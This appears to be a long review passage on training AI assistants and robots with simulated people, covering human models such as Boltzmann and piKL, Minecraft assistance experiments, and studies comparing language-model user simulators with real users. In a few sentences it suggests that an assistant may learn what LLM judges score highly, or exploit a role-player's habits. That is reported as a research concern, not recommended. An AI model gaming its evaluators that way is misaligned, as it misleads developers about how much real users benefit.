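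In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method in Multi-Strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA or the maximum-entropy method. Chaudhary and colleagues suspect all three were close to the best possible score there.

The search can find neglected partners within the generator's range, but it can't extend that range. The researchers also penalise the adversary for moving too far from the usual codes. Regret is calculated from the game's points, and a partner who wants a soup with both onions and tomatoes would score nothing when paired with a copy of itself, just like the partner in the corner. Its regret could never be positive, so the adversary would not favour it even if the generator could produce it.

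### Varying the kitchen as well

The methods so far vary the partners but keep the kitchen fixed. Zhang and colleagues varied both in Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They trained six partners in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens and saved each one at an early, middle and late stage of training. The final agent trained with these saved partners across the same range of kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some understanding of what the partner is about to do. Without this prediction task, its scores with unfamiliar agents fell.

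CECP had the highest scores in the study with 73 people, although the two kitchens were new to it and most of the competing agents had trained in them. GAMMA and GOAT were not among the competitors. CECP's partners were not especially varied. They scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently a population's members act in the same situation, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for the maximum-entropy method and 0.43 for CoMeDi. A wider range of situations seems to have helped more than a wider range of partners would have, which fits the earlier finding that many failures in *Overcooked* come from unfamiliar states.

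The agent did adapt to its partners in some ways. In one situation, it was holding an onion when the nearest pot contained one onion and a farther pot contained two. It usually used the nearest pot and left the rest to its partner if the partner was skilled, but walked to the farther pot if the partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would start cooking. However, the researchers found that the agent's internal code represented the partner's general skill and not its specific intentions. They also say the variety of partners and kitchens in training limits how well the method can perform.

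In all these human studies, as in most research with *Overcooked*, every player had the same goal, so the improvements are in working with people whose style of play is unfamiliar.

### What more samples cannot supply

If a certain kind of person makes up one per cent of a sampler's distribution, 36 independent draws will include no one of that kind about 70 per cent of the time, while 630 draws will miss them only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples therefore makes it more likely that rare kinds of people are included, but it cannot add kinds that the simulation is unable to produce.

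Suppose the robot that trained with Ada and Ben goes to work for Cleo, who wants her papers in piles on the floor, arranged by date. On the first day, Cleo takes papers off the desk. Ada does this too and Ben never does, so the robot concludes that Cleo is like Ada and files everything. Another million training episodes with Ada and Ben would only make it more confident. Adding people who want half or a third of their papers filed would not help, because the generator has a setting for how many papers to file but none for putting them on the floor. Hidden-utility partners, whose goals are weighted sums of events the designer chose, have the same limitation if the designer leaves out the event that matters.

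The designer could add a setting for the floor, but another client might want the papers scanned or given to a colleague. The designer could instead try to include every possible preference. Even if the robot can only file or leave each paper, 20 papers allow 2²⁰ different preferences, more than a million. If the simulation makes them all equally likely, watching a person deal with ten papers reveals nothing about the other ten, because every combination remains equally probable, so the robot would have to learn about each paper separately. Similarly, in the theory of domain randomization, for any policy there is some set of M simulators in which its worst loss grows at least with the square root of M, provided that the interaction is long enough.

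An assistant learns quickly about a new person only if its training population has some structure, for example if people who file their bills usually file their receipts too. The same structure makes some kinds of people improbable or impossible in the simulation. Engineers who simulate physics face the same trade-off, but they can measure a real floor to learn roughly what range of friction to simulate.

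Recordings of real people are the nearest equivalent, and they worked well in *Overcooked* because the game already defined the score. From a recording of Cleo, the designer would learn that some people put papers on the floor, but not her θ, which the simulator needs to calculate the robot's reward. Someone would still have to decide whether she wanted the papers in order, wanted the desk clear, or was only looking for a lost receipt.

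## What if the goal is familiar but the person's behaviour is not?

Suppose the robot that trained with Ada and Ben works for a man who, like Ben, wants his papers left where they are, but who lifts them off the desk every morning to look for his glasses. The robot mistakes him for Ada, as it did Cleo, and files everything. His preference, unlike Cleo's, was in the training population, so adding more preferences would not help him. The robot made the mistake because its human model connected his behaviour to the wrong preference.

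### The Boltzmann model of noisy choice

Many researchers assume that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The Boltzmann model expresses this as

πᴴ(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)),

where Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward that a person with preference θ can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1, the person chooses tea 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3. When β is zero, the choice is random. An agent can combine this formula with Bayes' rule to work backwards from choices to preferences.

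The Boltzmann model treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, but people have habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Even if the agent already knows that the person wants a short walk, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day. An agent that did not know the person's preferences might instead wrongly infer that the person likes something about route A, such as the view.

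Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the same formula to whole ways of behaving. It assumes that a person adopts a habit and keeps to it, and that people are more likely to adopt better habits. Four days on route A are then good evidence that the person will take it again. Laidlaw and Dragan compared the two models on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance, while the alternative did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate people. The players' goal was known, so the Boltzmann model failed because of its assumptions about how people pursue a goal. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that a model that can't explain behaviour when the goal is known is poorly suited to inferring the goal when it isn't.

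### A goal the person cannot communicate

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong assumption about a person's behaviour leaves them with no way to get what they want. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

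The robot assumes that the person chooses as if working alone and makes no mistakes. Someone who wants the first shape must then place their block at the side, while someone who wants the second is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If the robot initially gives the first shape probability b, its probability after seeing a block at the side is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.3, this comes to 0.46. The robot still assigns the second shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes that shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the second shape. Whenever b is below one third, nothing the person does will produce the first shape, even though the robot gave that shape some probability from the start.

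Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should assume the person is thinking about how the robot will interpret each move. Someone who wants the second shape would then put their block on top, because that leaves no doubt. So a block at the side clearly signals the first shape, whatever the robot believed before.

This works only if people think about how the robot will interpret their actions. If someone who wants the second shape puts a block at the side without doing so, the robot will now build the wrong thing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised similar concerns, but argue that their robot still gives people more control over the outcome because it responds more strongly to what they do.

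### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues tests human models on a much larger problem. One player sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. They build it together on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The blueprint, θ, is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. The players share a reward for how much closer each action brings the building to the blueprint. A correct action earns one point, and an action that has to be undone loses one.

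The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, the method that produced the walking controllers in the relay experiment. The assistant had to learn to guess which house the person wanted and to build it at the same time, from a reward that also depended on what the simulated person did. Most of its early attempts to build were mistakes, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best of many versions built about 7 per cent of the house.

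The AssistanceZero method separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A network uses the history of the game to estimate which block belongs at each position, what the person will do next, which of the assistant's actions are promising, and how much reward is still to come. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these estimates to try out many possible continuations before the assistant acts.

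Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent probability that a position should contain a brick and a 30 per cent probability that it should be empty. Placing a brick there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the assistant should place it. If the probability of a brick were 40 per cent, the average would be −0.2 and the assistant would do better to wait. During training, the simulator reveals the true blueprint afterwards, so the network can learn to predict it directly instead of relying on the noisy reward. The network also learns to prefer the actions the search selected.

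The researchers tested this assistant on new houses with a simulated person that imitated human players. Together they completed 79.8 per cent of the house on average, and the simulated person placed or broke 158 blocks. Working alone, the simulated person completed 70.8 per cent and placed or broke 200 blocks. The assistant built about 27 per cent of the house. It did equally well when the researchers turned off its search during the test, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation then.

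### Eight simulated people

These results still depended on one simulated person. To find out which human model produces the most useful assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues built eight. Two maximised reward. One of these used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann model, and the other used AlphaZero, which had mastered chess and Go through self-play. Three more were networks that imitated people. The researchers had recorded 18 games by five people, half played alone and half with an experienced human assistant. They trained one network on each half and one on all the games.

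The last three models used piKL, a method that combines imitation with planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it because networks that imitate expert players tend to play worse than the experts do. In its basic form, piKL looks for the way of acting π that maximises

average reward − λ · D(π ‖ τ),

where τ is the imitation network's behaviour, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ sets the penalty for departing from τ. For a single choice, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is the action's reward. If τ gave every action the same probability, this would be the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. In effect, the Boltzmann model starts from random behaviour and piKL starts from what people usually do.

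Suppose that, at some point in building a house, people continue the wall 60 per cent of the time, start the roof 30 per cent of the time and misplace a block 10 per cent of the time. Continuing the wall and starting the roof each earn one point, and the mistake loses one. With λ = 1, piKL gives these moves probabilities of about 66, 33 and 1.5 per cent. It makes fewer mistakes than a model that only imitates people, but keeps their preference for finishing the wall first. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives 47, 47 and 6 per cent, because it uses only the reward, which is the same for the wall and the roof.

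Planning can also make predictions more accurate. In chess, Jacob and colleagues used a search with a similar effect. It correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves of players rated around 1900, compared with 53.2 per cent for imitation alone. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) varies λ to simulate players of different skill levels.

The table shows how the Minecraft models compared with real people playing alone. Prediction error is again the average of −ln q, here for the actions people took. Lower is better. The imitation and piKL rows are for the versions based on all 18 games.

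| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built far too quickly and predicted people badly. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but it built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. A misplaced block can create a situation absent from the recordings, where another error is more likely. The piKL model predicted almost as well and built at about the same speed as people. The researchers chose its balance between reward and imitation partly to match people's speed.

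### Testing every assistant with every simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a separate assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight, making 64 pairings. The houses always came from the same collection, so the pairings differed mainly in how the simulated person behaved. This makes the experiment an unusually direct test of what an assistant does when a person pursues a familiar kind of goal in an unfamiliar way.

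Most assistants reduced the simulated person's work, and the house was no less complete. Assistants trained with piKL did best overall, both in how much of the house the pair completed and in how few actions the person needed. Those trained with PPO or AlphaZero did worst.

Laidlaw and colleagues see this as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The details of the game suggest two reasons why such models train poor assistants. A partner that finishes nearly the whole house in five minutes leaves little for an assistant to do, so the assistant gets little practice in helping someone slow. The reward also barely constrains the order in which blocks are placed. An assistant could learn from real players that people usually build a roof after finishing a wall, but a reward-maximising partner may place blocks in an order that no person would use. The experiment does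 not show how much each reason contributed.

The comparison also favoured piKL to some extent. Six of the eight test partners came from recordings of the same five people, so their behaviour was never far from what an assistant trained with piKL had seen. piKL also plans, which gives it something in common with the two reward-maximising partners. But *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with simulated users of language models, where practice with a simulator trained on real users' messages carried over best to other simulators.

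### Sixteen people with assigned houses

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant trained with piKL on 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an expert human assistant, and with a network trained to imitate the human assistant. Participants were not told which assistant they were working with.

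Participants needed significantly fewer actions to build the house with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the model that imitated the human assistant. AssistanceZero had therefore learned enough from simulated people to help real ones. The researchers did not test the assistants trained with PPO or AlphaZero partners on people, so it is unknown whether the ranking from the 64 pairings holds with real people.

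The researchers assigned each participant a random house from the test set and displayed it in the game as a translucent outline. These houses were new to the assistant, but they and the training houses came from the same collection, which people had built in Minecraft for an earlier project. The study therefore shows that the assistant could cope with real people's behaviour when their goals were new examples of a familiar kind. Someone who wanted to build a maze or a statue might have been much harder to help.

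### Options the person never had

An agent can also misread a person because it is wrong about what they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shop also sells a dull-looking packet that costs less and contains more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

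Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice depends on the choice set, which is all the options the person could have chosen. Suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer either packet, and that the preferred one is worth one point more to them. With β = 2, a shopper who saw both would buy the preferred packet 88 per cent of the time, so one purchase of the expensive packet makes the robot 88 per cent sure that the shopper prefers it. After three such purchases, the odds are about 400 to 1. But if the shopper noticed only the expensive packet, they would have bought it whatever they preferred, and the robot should have learned nothing about their preference.

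Freedman and colleagues studied such errors in simulations where a person demonstrates a route across a grid with patches of lava. The robot infers from the route how the person feels about lava and long journeys. They measured regret, which is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's actual options.

The typical error did no harm because it did not change the robot's plan. The average regret was 0.23 when the robot's list included all the person's routes and a better one that the person did not have. It rose to 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the person also had routes that were missing from the robot's list. The person's choice could then be the worst route on the robot's list. In one example, someone with only bad routes chose the least bad one. It was longer and crossed more lava than any other route on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the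 person wanted long journeys through lava.

Some of these errors cancel out on average. If the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the two lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should generally assume people have many options, which makes the most harmful kind of error less likely. This advice would not help in the peanuts example, where the robot wrongly assumed the shopper had noticed an option.

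### How accurate a human model needs to be

No designer will have a perfect model of human behaviour, and even small errors in the model can lead an agent to large errors about a person's preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this for continuous actions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They constructed a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred preferences are far from the truth. This person departs from the model at precisely the actions the agent happens to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

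They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D(real behaviour ‖ human model),

where the divergence D is an average over the situations the person encounters and c is a positive constant. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the error about preferences. The result requires that behaviour respond to preferences in a regular way. Roughly, if someone likes chocolate more and more, an action that has become less attractive as a result must not become attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this rule, so the guarantee does not always apply.

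To test the idea with real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. An agent that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimates improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into its model of human behaviour.

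An agent can learn well from irrational people if it knows how they are irrational. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harms inference far more than the irrationality itself. One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without seeing a larger one farther away. An agent that assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

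## How do language-model assistants trained on simulated users fare with real ones?

Developers who train a conversational assistant in simulation usually model the human by giving a language model a description of what a user wants and instructing it to play that user, rather than by writing a formula. In the training loop, the description takes the place of θ and the language model supplies the human policy. Researchers call this a user simulator and use it both to test assistants and to train them. Companies built most of these language models to be helpful assistants, so the models may not be good at playing an impatient customer.

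### How simulated users differ from people

τ-bench is a widely used test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the part to 451 people instead. These participants worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, and the researchers compared them with 31 language models in the same role.

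The comparison produces a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = ( D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + 100 · (1 − MAE) ) / 6.

The four D terms concern the conversation itself: the user's style of writing (D1), how much information the user gives and how early (D2), how the user handles uncertainty and clarification (D3), and how the user reacts when something goes wrong (D4). Each term averages several habits that a program can count, such as the share of messages containing "please" or "thanks". If a habit has frequency M among simulated users and H among people, its score is

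100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

People were polite in 15.3 per cent of their messages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the same customers, was polite in 49.0 per cent, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29 per cent of people's messages and 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7.

The other two terms measure consequences. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups tasks by difficulty and averages the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. The mean absolute error (MAE) compares the ratings a language model and a person gave to the same conversation.

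The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When the researchers compared separate groups of people with each other, the groups scored 92.7, which is roughly the highest score to expect from a simulator. The widest gap was in style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

Simulated users were too cooperative. When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, he typed only those. GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember its order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns and the person in eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The person repeated that it was the wrong reservation, but GPT-4o apologised for its own confusion and asked the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking.

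The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe this result as an "easy mode".

Simulated users also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55 per cent of the scale's width for how human-like the agent's manner was and by 18 per cent for overall performance, though slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final state of a database with the expected one, did not match people's judgments well either. People considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. Many training methods use either simulated users' ratings or an automatic check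 as the reward, so they could still reward the agent for the wrong things even if the simulated users behaved more realistically.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated user more difficult by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. Over 50 tasks, it became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial was small and tested only one prompt, so a different prompt might do better.

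In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent on 375 business tasks and changed only the simulated user, which moved the agent's average score by 15.2 points. In about a quarter of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke its own instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. These lapses had little effect on the score but saved the agent about one tool call on average. An agent trained with such users would presumably get less practice at finding things out.

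### Which people the simulators represent worst

Zhou and colleagues recruited only people living in the United States, most of whom spoke English as their main language. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Within the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

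The agent's success rate was 50.6 per cent with speakers of the standard dialect and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American English. Its calibration error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of the standard dialect and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. The difference in success grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent respectively, although this age group included only 22 speakers of African American English.

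All participants outside the United States were aged 18 to 34. In that age group, the simulators' calibration error was highest for speakers of African American English and Indian participants, at 18.9 for both, compared with 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries. Most of these groups had about 40 members who did four tasks each, so the smaller differences in calibration may be due to chance.

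The researchers did not ask the simulator to imitate any of these groups, and they compared every group with the same simulated success rates, so the calibration error measures how far each group is from the default simulated customer. Part of the error also comes from sorting tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. A task with five failures is often easier than that record suggests, whoever the user is. This could explain some of the gap on tasks where the agent never succeeded in simulation but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans, but not why the error was so much larger for one dialect than for another.

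Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated users and 24.5 per cent of those with people. In most of the other failures with people, the user had misunderstood the task, been ambiguous or followed only some of the instructions. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see relatively few such cases, although an agent that serves the public has to handle them often.

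### Changing only the simulator

Neither of these studies trained an agent, but Suh and colleagues did, in an experiment designed to isolate the effect of the simulated user. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of one small assistant, a three-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The copies differed only in the simulator they trained with.

The simulated users' goals in training came from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. A language model summarised what each real user had wanted. The simulated user received this summary, which was hidden from the assistant. After at most five exchanges, two other language models that could see the summary scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant's reward was their average score.

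The main comparison is between two simulators built from the same language model. The role-player was an ordinary chat model instructed to act as a user. The learned simulator was the same model after further training to predict what real users wrote next in WildChat.

The researchers then recruited 283 people, who each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant talked to two assistants at once for at least five turns. At every turn they saw both replies, chose the better one, and continued from there.

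People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). They preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3 per cent of the time. Both differences are statistically significant.

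Yet training against the role-player had seemed to work very well, raising that assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in new conversations with the role-player. To investigate, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did with human models in Minecraft. The table gives some of the scores. A third training simulator is a role-player with a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user. A second learned simulator comes from later conversations with different assistants, and no assistant trained with it.

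| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with role-player and personas | Trained with learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Some simulators are harder to satisfy than others, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The assistant trained with the role-player and the one trained with the learned simulator scored almost equally when the role-player was the user. When either learned simulator was the user, the assistant trained with the role-player scored nearly 10 points lower than the other. The assistant trained with the learned simulator had the highest score in every row, including those for simulators it wasn't trained with.

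The table also suggests some caution about testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators. With the learned simulators, the assistant trained with the role-player still scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people noticed no improvement. Language models scored these conversations by the same criteria as in training, so the assistant may partly have learned what such judges score highly. Tests with unfamiliar simulators ranked the assistants more reliably than a test with the familiar one, but still overstated how much they had improved.

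### Longer conversations, personas and larger models

When the learned simulator played the user, the disadvantage of practising with a role-player grew with the length of the conversation. For this comparison, Suh and colleagues used an assistant whose role-player had opened each training conversation with a real user's first message and then continued alone. Both this assistant and the one trained with the learned simulator did worse in longer conversations, but the one trained with the role-player declined faster. When its own role-player played the user, it was behind by about the same amount at every length.

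A plausible reason is that a role-player's replies are predictable, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations. A real user's messages may take it outside that range, where small errors can accumulate, as they did for the imitated builders in Minecraft. In the study with people, the advantage of the assistant trained with the learned simulator also tended to grow from turn to turn, but the differences between turns were too uncertain to establish a trend.

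The researchers used WildBench to compare more variants than a human study would allow. It contains 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1 per cent of the checklist items. Training with the plain role-player raised this to 53.6 per cent, starting from real first messages raised it to 56.6, and adding personas raised it to 57.7. The assistant trained with the learned simulator reached 61.5. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real first messages only 51.0 per cent of the time, so the personas may have contributed nothing.

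Replacing the model behind the role-player with a newer, larger one of 32 billion parameters did not help significantly either. The share of items the assistants satisfied rose only from 57.7 to 59.2 per cent. Enlarging the learned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters did help, raising the share from 60.7 to 64.8 per cent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, whereas a larger learned simulator captures more of the variety in real messages.

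The benefit was greatest in open-ended work. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the learned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist than the one trained with the plain role-player, and in editing it satisfied 10.2 points more. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and programming, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on following the user.

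Benchmarks of this kind can show an improvement from training when tests with people show none. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained one 55.4 per cent of the time, a small but significant advantage that did not appear in the human study. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that every assistant trained against a simulator, including the one trained with an ordinary prompted model, did better on WildBench than the untrained version. Given Suh and colleagues' results, that is only weak evidence that real users would have preferred all of them.

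Suh and colleagues' results also appear to conflict with the User-Sim Index. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, a simulator trained by the same method Suh and colleagues used, on the users' side of WildChat. It scored 62.0, below many ordinary chat models. This is probably because a customer in τ-bench must follow long, detailed instructions about orders and accounts, which models trained only to imitate casual users do badly. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the customer. A simulator can therefore be useful for training assistants for one kind of work even if it simulates users poorly in another.

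These results come from small assistants and conversations in English, and the human study covered only writing. A much more capable assistant might generalise better from practice with a role-player, or it might become better at exploiting the role-player's habits.

### From a simulated home to a physical robot

An agent trained with a simulated user doesn't always visibly fail outside the simulation. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to control a household robot. The agent looks for objects in a home and asks a question when an instruction is vague. For example, if it is told to bring a snack and finds two doughnuts, it can ask which one the user would like. During training, Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the user and had access to what the robot had seen so far.

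The researchers tested the agent on 65 simulated tasks with deliberately vague instructions, and it succeeded on 56.9 per cent of them. They then used it to control a physical robot in a household setting, without retraining the part that plans and asks questions. It succeeded on 55.0 per cent of tasks of the same kind.

The two figures are close, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of a real user, because the physical trials also changed the rooms, the camera images and the robot's movements. When instructions were vague, the robot averaged only 0.55 questions per attempt in the physical trials, so it asked nothing in at least 45 per cent of those attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the agent handles unfamiliar answers.

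The tasks also leave little room for misunderstanding. When the robot asks which of two doughnuts to bring, "the white one" is a complete answer, whereas a reply such as "make it better" in a writing task leaves almost everything unspecified. Mi and colleagues also restricted the simulated user's preferences to objects in the scene, and they note that real users may introduce new goals halfway through a task. A user who decides against all the available snacks would be a harder test than one choosing between two doughnuts.

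### A simulator trained to be difficult

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, describe a simulator that they trained to reproduce the awkward behaviour that role-players leave out. They first trained a language model on 21.2 million examples of what people wrote next in a conversation. They then taught it to produce a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies.

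The recorded thoughts also showed which behaviours make real users hard to serve. The researchers used a language model to help sort these behaviours into 13 categories. The most common, at 40.7 per cent of the instances counted, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. The next most common were adding or tightening requirements after the assistant had made progress (13.4 per cent) and not answering a clarifying question (11.1 per cent). In a final stage of training, the researchers rewarded the simulator for showing one of these behaviours at a suitable moment, naturally, and consistently with the facts of the scenario.

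The researchers then trained agents by reinforcement learning, some against MIMESIS and some against GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. They tested the agents in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. The average rose to 31.1 when another model used the simulator's private thoughts to write coaching notes on the agent's replies during training.

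None of the nine evaluation users was human; five were commercial or general-purpose chat models and four were simulators released by other groups. The results were consistent across them, so the agents are unlikely to have learned only the quirks of MIMESIS. But an assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' role-player also improved with every simulator they tried, yet not with people, so the size of the benefit for real users remains unknown.

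Phan and colleagues compare their simulators with people on one measure, the agent's success rate. They report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6 per cent of τ-bench conversations with real users and in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when three leading commercial models played the user. With every purpose-built simulator they tested, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. However, Zhou and colleagues also obtained exactly 63.6 per cent with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that study, the change of agent may explain some of the gap between real users and commercial simulators.

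### Users who want different things

These studies mostly vary how users talk rather than what they value. In both τ-bench studies, participants acted out goals the researchers assigned them, and the simulated users had the same goals. In MIMESIS, difficult users withhold information and change their demands, but the researchers did not set out to give them values new to the agent. The studies therefore belong with the experiments on familiar goals and unfamiliar behaviour.

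In the study by Suh and colleagues, the simulated users had thousands of different goals, but the judges applied one set of criteria for a good conversation to all of them. Some participants in the human study wanted brief, plain text, and the assistant trained with the learned simulator tended to lose on these requests because people found its answers too long or too literary. A more realistic simulator might not have corrected this, because even if it had asked for brevity exactly as a real person would, the reward would still have come from the same criteria.

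The closest test of differing preferences comes from Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, short for few-shot preference optimization. Their method treats each user as a separate task, as in meta-reinforcement learning. A simulated user compares pairs of answers to various questions and marks the better one in each pair. The assistant, a model with three billion parameters, receives a few of these marked pairs together with a new question, and training adjusts it to favour the answer that this particular user would choose. Averaged over many users, the training minimises

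E over users [ loss( new comparison | N earlier comparisons by the same user ) ].

The same question can therefore have opposite correct answers for two users, and the assistant can work out which applies only from the earlier comparisons. This setup is much closer to sampling θ than those of the other studies. Singh and colleagues explicitly model their approach on domain randomization in robotics, treating each simulated person as one of the varied environments.

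To create 1,500 simulated people for general questions, they had a language model write descriptions of people with each combination of age, gender and region. Many descriptions were too vague to determine a choice. One that did not mention diet could lead the model to prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a description was too vague, a model picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to keep later choices consistent. This made the simulated people far more predictable. The entropy of their choices fell from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.13.

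With simulated people who had not appeared in training, the personalised answers beat those of the original model 82.6 per cent of the time. A version that first wrote a description of the user won 90.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a model given the true description.

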